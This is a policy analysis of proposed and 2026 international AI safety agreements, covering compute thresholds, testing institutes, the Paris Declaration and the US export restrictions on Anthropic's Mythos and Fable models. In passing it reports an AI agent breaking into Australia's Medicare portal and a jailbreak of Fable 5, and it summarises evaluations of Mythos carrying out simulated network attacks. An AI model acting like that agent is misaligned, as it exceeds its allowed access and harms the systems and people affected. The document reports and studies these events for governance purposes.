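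The threshold for a large quantity of chips would decide which countries the agreement covers. Trager's threshold of 1,000 chips would leave out most universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a much stricter one in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under that rule, nearly every country with a serious computer science department would have chips to declare.

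### How well chips work as a reward

Chips have a major advantage over the nuclear technology that states received under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they go out of date. A country that left the agreement would keep its existing chips but lose access to the next generation, and its data centres would be well behind within a few years. The supply is also easy to control because, as Belfield points out, a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the main steps of production. A few governments could therefore enforce the condition on everyone else.

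A country could join, buy chipmaking equipment, build a factory and leave, and the factory would go on producing chips for many years. Scher and colleagues would therefore normally let members buy chips but require consensus on their treaty's governing council before anyone sold them the equipment. O'Keefe has the same worry about computing hardware and model weights that richer members share with poorer ones. Subsidised access to a model on someone else's servers is safer for the donor, who can switch it off, but that may also make it less valuable to the recipient.

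The reward also has little effect on the two most important developer home states. The United States leads the group that would withhold the chips, so it has no reason to fear losing them. China already faces American export controls and is trying to build its own supply. The agreement would offer China a way to get those controls relaxed, but Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely.

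Deploying states can avoid the condition by renting chips. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, non-members could not buy AI chips, but they could still use chips in a member state over the internet unless the members banned that too. Chip access therefore gives only host states a good reason to join.

### Duties that follow the model

A coalition could avoid classifying states. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes attaching binding duties to the most powerful AI systems, whoever built them.

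The model is the set of common rules that governments agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. Regulators pick out these banks first by size and then by judging how closely each bank is tied to others, how easily others could replace it, and how complex it is. The chosen banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own failure. Governments remained free to regulate all other banks as they wished.

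The AI version would have three layers. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for systems above a threshold of both computation and capability. In the second layer, governments would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as evaluation methods. Each country would decide everything else for itself, including rules on deployment and government purchasing.

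This differentiates almost purely by role. Switzerland would owe nothing under the binding layer until somebody trained a sufficiently powerful model there, and then it would owe the same as the United States. Stauffacher argues that this neutrality would let rival powers negotiate such a rule. He may be right about the principle, but the proposed threshold starts between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, so, like California's, it would have covered no Chinese model by Epoch AI's count. American senators would probably have objected to this, as they did to Kyoto, even though the rule named no country.

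#### Where to set the number

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, mostly well below those in domestic law. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would therefore bring in many more developers, and with them several more governments.

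Any fixed computation threshold also becomes less useful each year, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls to about a third of the previous year's level every year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2030, or 81 times less. A coalition that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as the ones it had set out to test. Stauffacher wants the UN's new scientific panel on AI to review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and a review at least once a year seems necessary.

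#### The capability half

Adding a capability test should help, because it measures what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. But Stauffacher describes this half of the threshold as capability "well beyond the prior state of the art" in one passage and as demonstrated frontier capabilities in the recommendations.

The choice of wording could decide whether most dangerous models are covered. Suppose an American company releases a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and a French company matches it six months later. The French model is just as dangerous, but the stricter wording would not cover it because it is not well beyond the state of the art. The looser wording is the better rule because it would cover both models.

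Under either wording, the duty applies only to models that have the relevant capability, but nobody can know whether a model has it until someone tests the model. The natural solution is to require a test for every model above the computing threshold and use the results to determine which further duties apply. The developer's home state would then owe at least one evaluation for each of these models, including those that turn out to be harmless.

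Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur through the laboratory work. A coalition could therefore use quick tests to release models from further duties, but would need more realistic tests before imposing restrictions.

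Stauffacher puts shared evaluation methods and common formats for incident reports in the voluntary layer, so members' results might not be comparable. A coalition that wanted a real testing condition would have to move at least the core methods into the binding layer.

#### Access as part of the bargain

Stauffacher doubts that most countries would accept any binding rules without better access to the technology, and he cites the unfulfilled hopes that many developing countries had for Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He proposes shared regional computing centres, help adapting open models to local languages and services, and public funding for open models. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published the weights, the data and the training method.

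This kind of access is more useful than chips to a country without large data centres. It fits the binding rules well as long as the open models stay below the threshold. An open model above it would need testing before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### Two governments in charge

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is mainly a ban. No member could allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, or more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Members would have 120 days to move all but their smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Some AI research would also become illegal.

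These duties are the same for all members, but on paper the United States and China would give up the most. Their companies would have to stop frontier training, while a country with no developer would lose only the chance to start. People everywhere could keep using existing models.

Power over the agreement would be much less equal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would make its main decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto. The treaty's technical staff would have to give both countries all the information it received. The two countries would also pay for the regular budget, which would partly compensate the other members.

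A university in Nairobi with three servers in one building, each holding eight H100 chips, would have 24 chips, enough to count as a declared site. A run of 10²² operations would take the university several days. Before starting a larger run, it would have to submit its code and data and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. An American company would need the same two approvals, so neither great power would be exempt, but Kenya would have no inspector in either country.

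The veto matters most for surprise visits to suspected secret sites. Any member can ask for such a visit, but the council must approve it by consensus. If the council approved a visit to a site in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have to open it within 24 hours, but the United States could veto a visit to a site in Nevada. China could still use its spies and satellites to check the Nevada site, while Kenya would have very few ways to do so.

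Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects real power, and say that the council could take in more members. They have a point, since the treaty would be useless without the United States and China. Still, the coalition could bar any state from voting on inspections of its own territory. If the two countries refused to join under that rule, the other members would at least learn how far they were willing to accept equal duties.

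### Pressure from the other direction

Another plan starts with the states that have no frontier developers. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that warn of extinction from superintelligent AI, want middle powers to form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Middle powers here are countries with some global influence but no realistic chance of winning the AI race.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, as if they faced an armed attack.

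The plan depends on members accepting a separate inspection system from the start, such as the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. This reverses the usual order, because the states that contribute least to the danger would take on duties first, and the developers' home states would do so later, under pressure.

If the United States stayed out, import restrictions would cut early members off from most of the AI they now use, which is American. Each would be tempted to leave to regain access, especially if Washington offered it a good deal.

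### Whose safety institute would test

Most of these proposals cover who must have rules in more detail than who would test the models. Scholefield and colleagues address the second question most directly, in their proposed "conditional AI safety treaty." Safety institutes would set a computing threshold, and public evaluators would examine every model above it at intervals during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike Trager's proposal, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

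The evaluators would need more access than a customer has, because some tests involve examining the model's weights and internal calculations or retraining it to see what it could be made to do. Scholefield and colleagues note, citing other researchers, that secrecy and security clearances may limit an institute to running such tests on models from its own country. They therefore suggest that institutes recognise each other's results, and that regional institutes serve countries without the money or experts to run their own.

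In practice, this would give most of the serious testing to the American institute and its Chinese counterpart. In 2025 China had no single official institute, but researchers had identified five bodies that did similar work. Everyone else would have to trust two governments that want their own companies to succeed. O'Keefe recognises that states may be lenient towards their national champions.

Some evidence suggests that foreign testers can get access to frontier models. The British and American institutes jointly tested two American companies' models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release. But the companies consented and the two countries are close allies, so the tests do not show whether OpenAI would admit Chinese testers, or whether a Chinese developer would admit American ones.

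A sensible compromise would put the home institute in charge of testing and require at least one institute from another member to take part. Rivals that could not accept each other's institutes might both accept one from a third country, such as Singapore. The other members should receive the methods and findings as well as the verdict, because evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has stated. Without these details, a government could not judge whether a test done for American users was relevant to its own users.

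The power to pause a model is harder to share. If only the home state's institute could use it, the other members would have no protection if that institute were lenient. If any member's institute could pause a model, Japan's could stop a training run in Texas, and the United States would almost certainly refuse to join. A compromise might let a group of foreign institutes demand further tests and a public explanation, while the home state makes the final decision. This would be a weak safeguard, but stronger than any the foreign institutes have now.

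The main duties under each proposal are as follows:

| Proposal | State with a frontier developer | State without one | Special role or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | License models, developers and large data centres | Pass the same laws; possibly ban trade with uncertified states | The international body can inspect for small states |
| O'Keefe | Hold models developed or deployed there to common standards | The same for models deployed there | The biggest winners share the benefits |
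| Belfield | Have certified rules on frontier AI and track chips | The same if it imports many advanced chips; otherwise nothing | Certified states can buy those chips |
| Stauffacher | Control extreme risks from models above the threshold | Almost nothing until such a model is trained there | Poorer states get help with access |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop frontier training, declare chips, accept inspectors | The same | The United States and China approve runs and inspections |
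| Scholefield and colleagues | Have models audited during development; pause them if necessary | Rely on other institutes or share a regional one | Institutes set the threshold |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Join, or face rising penalties | Accept inspection and restrict AI trade with outsiders | States without developers act first |

### Can outsiders influence the home states at all?

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that other countries have almost no influence over how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that trying to gain influence does harm.

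His main example is the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement has been delayed several times, and he expects that whenever a rule becomes burdensome, an American developer will ask its government to threaten retaliation. The EU spread its privacy rules around the world while few politicians were paying attention, but AI is now a matter of national strategy, and American politicians can win votes by defying foreign regulators. He sees even less hope in the UN, which can't compel a great power to do anything.

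Leicht says Conjecture and ControlAI are honest about what real pressure would take. He thinks this also makes it easier to see the plan's flaws, which are that it has no way to back down and that every member would gain by defecting. He adds that such campaigns make safety look like a foreign attempt to control American business, and that they ask middle powers to use scarce influence on a global cause. He would rather these governments prepare for misuse, job losses and instability at home.

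Much of this is convincing. The history of Kyoto and Paris also suggests that other countries cannot keep the United States in an agreement its government dislikes. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their aims, but making a treaty work among its members is easier than forcing a superpower to join.

Leicht makes an exception for countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain, which he says have real leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. Belfield is a little more hopeful, suggesting that if the United States shut its allies out of a joint AI project, they could threaten to pool Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese chip technology with European and Canadian talent and energy. But he doubts the threat because the Asian allies rely on American protection against China. This leverage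 might win the allies a seat in negotiations, but probably would not force an unwilling American government to open its developers to inspection.

A testing condition need not depend on coercion. If a coalition requires its members to check frontier models before their hospitals and ministries use them, it regulates its members' own purchases. Leicht argues that a condition for entering a large market amounts to control over development if companies must change how they build their models to meet it. That is true of a demand to retrain a model, but much less so of a request to test a finished one, particularly when the developer already gives the American institute early access.

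Leicht's own programme also requires tests. A government that wants to protect its power grid from AI-assisted attacks has to know what the latest models can do to it. If it can't examine them, it must rely on the developer's account or learn from the first attack. Middle powers therefore have a selfish reason to build safety institutes and share their results, even if no American or Chinese company ever changes its plans in response.

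But a coalition of this kind could test only the models that developers were willing to show it. It could refuse to buy a model it had not been allowed to examine, though it could do nothing about a model that a company kept for internal use. To examine those models, it would need the consent of the company or its home state, and most proposals that claim a right to examine them assume that the United States, China or both have already joined.

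## Declarations and organisations of 2026: what joining requires today

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris that supports outside evaluation of frontier models. Nine governments also signed it, but the United States and China did not. It was one of several AI agreements that governments joined that year, and a state could join most of them without testing anything.

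### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three commitments. Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable "based on their role in this ecosystem". They will also share information about serious incidents and warn each other early. The French hosts published the same declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

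The second commitment refers to the roles of policy makers, researchers and developers. It does not distinguish governments that have a frontier developer from those that have none, and France, the home of Mistral, made the same promises as Sierra Leone.

These promises would still require different work from states with and without frontier developers. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. France would have to supervise Mistral. Sierra Leone has no such company, but it could recognise another country's standards and apply them to the models its ministries buy, which is a cheap way for a poor state to take part. The declaration does not specify which country's authorities are responsible when an American company trains a model in Texas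 and sells it in Freetown. If the American authorities are responsible, strict compliance would mostly mean following voluntary rules.

| Subject | Policy makers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Help build the common framework; publish findings that are not sensitive | The same, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Risks of a model | No specific promise | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
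| Stopping a model | No specific promise | Have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Large-scale damage | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible, including across borders | No specific promise |
| Whistleblowers | Offer secure and confidential channels | Recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers |

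The developers' promises are more concrete, but the one on evaluation is heavily qualified. Besides the words in the table, the support must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives the American safety institute early access could reasonably claim to have kept this promise without changing anything.

The promise on shutdown goes further than current law in California or New York. Because it covers internal use, it would apply to an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI didn't record that break-in until weeks later. A developer also can't shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published.

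Governments committed to less. Their firmest individual promise concerns whistleblowers, which would matter in San Francisco or Paris but hardly at all in a country where nobody works for a frontier developer. They only "recognize the need" for clearer law on damage, so a hospital in Sierra Leone harmed by a faulty model would have no new claim against anyone.

### Companies that signed without their governments

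Only three of the nine companies come from countries that signed: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Synthesia from Britain. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face have their headquarters in the United States, Black Forest Labs is German, and Domyn is Italian. The absence of the United States matters much more than that of Germany and Italy, which makes little difference because the EU's AI Act applies to their companies anyway. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer also stayed out.

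The declaration sets no penalties and names no body to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. The American government could check, because it has legal power over the companies' records and staff, but it has not promised to do so. Japan can cite the declaration when asking OpenAI for test results, but OpenAI can reply that it does not consider the request appropriate.

Washington could also prevent a company from keeping its promise. An order like the one that limited foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June could stop a company from showing a new model to British or Japanese evaluators, and the company would almost certainly obey the order rather than the declaration. So when developers accept duties that their home state does not, other countries can rely on the promise only as long as both the company and its government are willing to honour it.

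The signatures are still useful. Canada could write the same promises into its purchasing contracts and require every supplier of a frontier model to show the results of an independent evaluation. OpenAI could hardly call that unreasonable after signing the declaration, and Google would have to meet the same terms to win the contract. Canada could thus make the voluntary promises enforceable for at least part of the market without needing American permission.

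Such a contract would need to define "independent", which the declaration does not. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations proposed a definition in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under this definition, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The evaluator should also have full editorial control over its report. A coalition could adopt these conditions quite easily, since a government with no AI specialists can still check who owns an evaluator and who pays it.

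### The Call for Control

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a larger group of governments had asked for stricter testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

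The Call demands that companies include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" in their own safety protocols, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. No signatory promises to pass a law requiring this, and without one a company can drop its protocol at any time.

Its second demand is for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The South Centre made a similar request in July. The third demand is for UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The institution could be anything from a conference secretariat to an inspectorate, depending on what verification comes to mean.

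Few of the signatories would have much to test at home. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The Call therefore came mainly from states that use or host other countries' models, and these states can easily demand duties that others will bear. But they are also exposed to a danger whose source they don't control. Anthony Albanese's name appeared on the Call about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach.

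Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the original Call and the Paris Declaration. France, Britain and Japan signed only the Paris Declaration, which replaced "mandatory" with "where appropriate". Governments may well have dropped the stronger word to bring in the developers and their home states, but there are more mundane explanations. For instance, Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

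Neither text requires a state to do anything before signing, and the Call remains open to leaders of other countries. Neither mentions common but differentiated responsibilities, which civil society groups asked for at the UN dialogue in July. The texts also give no government the right to examine a model, although the G7 has separately considered access for "trusted partners".

### The network of testing institutes

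The Paris Declaration looks to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make test results comparable and available in more regions. The network began in 2024 as a group of safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, which is one of the two main home states of AI developers along with the United States, is not a member.

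#### Do members have equal standing?

Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested dividing the Network into tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, which could join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Companies, researchers and other governments could be observers. A secretariat would have a few permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States.

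These tiers depend on a state's ability to test, whether or not it has a frontier developer. Singapore would probably have been a core member and Kenya an associate, though neither has one. China might have taken part only through individual researchers or institutions, because existing members distrusted its government.

The Network had no formal rules on membership or decisions at the time. In its July 2026 account, UK AISI lists the ten members alphabetically and mentions no ranks. Britain does have a special role as coordinator, which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced along with the Network's new name.

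Equal membership in the Network does not give every country equal access to models. The American and British institutes test models before release under agreements with the developers, and Kenya does not gain such agreements by being a member. Adan and colleagues hoped that institutes with access would share their results with the rest. But they recognised that companies may be less willing to open their models if many governments will read the findings, and that governments may keep results on cyberattacks to themselves or share them only with close intelligence partners.

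#### What the joint tests let smaller members do

The Network has run three joint tests, mainly to find out how institutes should test. In the first, members compared their methods and ran the same model through two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, as Singapore AISI's *a pilot testing exercise from the international network of ai safety institutes* describes. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined whether models followed safety rules equally well in different languages. Kenya also took part in the second, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

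The third and largest test dealt with agents and had two parts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked through about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 simulated tools, in nine languages including Kiswahili, Hindi and Farsi. France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools. Kenya and five other countries translated the material and had people judge the results in their own languages.

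Even in their best languages, the two models behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of cases. The rate reached 60 to 70% for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation. This suggests that agents are less safe than chatbots, but the evidence is weak because the samples were small and the two exercises used different models.

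The result about judging is more useful for a poor country. The institutes also had two other models grade the agents, which would be cheaper than using human reviewers. The models' grades differed from human grades about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient, because the models missed nuances and inconsistencies. A small institute that relied on these grades would pass behaviour that a Kiswahili speaker would have failed, so there is a good technical reason to pay for local testers, besides fairness.

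Britain led the other part, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the tests, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse transcripts of what the agents had done. Between 13 and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed involved faults in the test computers, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. Institutes catch such faults by reading transcripts, which a country can do without running the tests itself.

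Joining the tests gave Kenya practice and some influence over methods that richer countries will use, but no check on any developer. UK AISI's account identifies the models only by letters, so a health ministry cannot use the results to decide which one to buy. Both models in the hacking part were open, so no developer had to give a foreign institute access to its systems.

In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance, meant for outside evaluators. France's institute also published advice for testers with little money, recommending that they identify the decision the test should inform and begin with light tests to see whether deeper ones are necessary. A coalition could take much of its testing method from this work, but it would have to add the obligation to test, which the Network has never imposed.

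### Two groups with other priorities

China's main contribution is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* by the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Ethiopia. Among them, only China is clearly home to frontier developers.

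Any state can join if the organisation's council approves, and there are no other criteria, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026). He goes through the agreement's main articles and describes no duty to test models. The agreement covers only civilian AI. One of its aims is to address risks, but most of the work he lists concerns training, technology and matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them.

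Members differ mainly in what they pay. The council will set contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten plus an extra one for the least developed countries. The council may also consider a state's level of development and ability to pay. China will therefore probably pay far more than Lesotho, but it has no extra safety duty for having frontier developers.

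China also has no formal veto, unlike the two great powers in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. The organisation's functions include aligning technical standards, so its members could in principle agree on a common test for Chinese models. SESEC wonders whether they will adopt Chinese standards instead, which seems more likely while most of them have little expertise of their own. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

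Pax Silica, the American-led group, focuses on supply chains. In August 2026 the State Department sought to commit up to $50 million to a system that would certify where chips, minerals and AI equipment came from, so that they could pass through partner countries faster. The system will start with ports and customs offices in Panama, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). These checks apply to goods, so a shipment of chips can pass them regardless of what model the buyer intends to train.

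The United States could attach a testing condition to this system, much as Belfield proposed for chip exports. But it would then have to explain why it asked Malaysia for testing that it leaves voluntary for companies in California.

So far states have been able to join several groups at once. Norway signed the Call and the Paris Declaration and has joined Pax Silica, according to Digital Watch's *ICESCO and Morocco sign agreement on AI and digital capacity building*. Kenya belongs to the testing network and the Shanghai organisation, and it signed the Call, as did Kazakhstan and South Africa. The draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" could make such combinations harder. If Washington sent the letter and counted the Shanghai organisation among these initiatives, Kenya would have to give up a source of training and technology to join Pax Silica, however well it tested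 the models it used.

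## States that deploy foreign models: access and the right to test

A state without a frontier developer can promise to test the models it uses, but it may need permission from the foreign companies that own them. Those companies' governments can forbid them to cooperate. In 2026, even close American allies had trouble getting and keeping permission.

### Britain tests Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. American government agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. The institute has agreements to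 evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. But British law doesn't govern Anthropic, so Britain was in the same position with Mythos as any other deploying state.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for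 the next best model.

No one defended these simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

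In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but the success at Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance. If a government had used the April results to reassure its power companies, that reassurance would have been out of date within weeks.

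The British tests are good evidence that a state can examine another country's frontier model before its public release. They also helped other governments, which could read the published results for free. But a state needs access to each new version to keep its results current, and Britain had that access only as long as Anthropic and the US government allowed it.

### The EU asks for the same model

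The European Union wanted to study Mythos too. It negotiated with Anthropic for weeks, and by early June the company had offered it access. OpenAI had also decided to let the European Commission use GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's cybersecurity model. Most other governments and central banks had no access to either model.

The EU has about 450 million people and a detailed AI law, so a country like Kenya could expect to wait longer than the EU or get no access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU lost its access within days of the offer because of an American order. The EU may never have used the model, since Reuters reported on 16 June that it was still seeking access.

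### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, was already on general release.

According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the directive was an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item is subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreigner access, and had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

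Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic was losing money because of the order, so its account may not be impartial. In a later letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised "significant progress" in addressing the risks, so his department evidently thought there was something to fix.

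Britain's institute and the US government had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Those tests didn't protect British access, because the order applied to British officials as it did to other foreign nationals, whether or not their governments had tested the model. A testing condition can therefore help a deploying state choose a model, but it can't guarantee that the state will keep access to it.

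The restrictions ended in stages:

- **26 June:** Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 for selected companies and agencies, all of them American.
- **30 June:** Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to the public, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) had reported it would.

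In early July, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to partners abroad. Chatham House presumed that the EU would get its access back but could not confirm it.

### "Trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, while the ban was in force. Diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) said several delegations asked Lutnick about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

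Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies would make a big difference to testing. If Japan were a trusted partner, its safety institute could examine a new model and warn the whole country. If the partner were a Japanese bank, it could repair its own systems, but the government would learn only what the bank chose to report.

The United States later used the same name for a programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found widespread confusion about how the programme worked. A coalition could use early access to reward members that test well, but only if it published the criteria for earning it. Otherwise a government could build an excellent institute and still be refused access without learning why.

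### The American review of new models

On 2 June, ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains how the review works:

1. The government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers.
2. The developer of such a model can give the government up to 30 days to assess it.
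3. The developer then shares the model with its trusted partners.
4. A public release usually follows, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

The order calls the review voluntary and says it does not authorise a licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review became one anyway. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but it has a good example. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group and said publicly that the government had asked it to. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The administration cleared a broad release on about 8 July.

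The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, may see it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret. Other governments therefore cannot tell which dangers American officials test for or what result would stop a release. Knowing that a review happened gives them some reassurance, but they can't use that review in place of their own.

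#### Open-weight models

Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts American models whose developers publish the weights. It doesn't cover Chinese developers either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

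A deploying state's institute can download an open model and run any test it likes without asking the developer or the home government. It can also retrain the model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. But it can begin only after the model is published, when criminals have the same files. If the home state has not tested the model, a public institute abroad may be the first independent body to examine it closely. A coalition of deploying states could usefully do this work, provided its members share the cost of the computers needed to run very large models.

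#### Can the companies share models with foreign governments?

The framework may limit foreign governments' access to closed models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as something outsiders did not know. Two reports about Britain give some idea of how the administration has acted.

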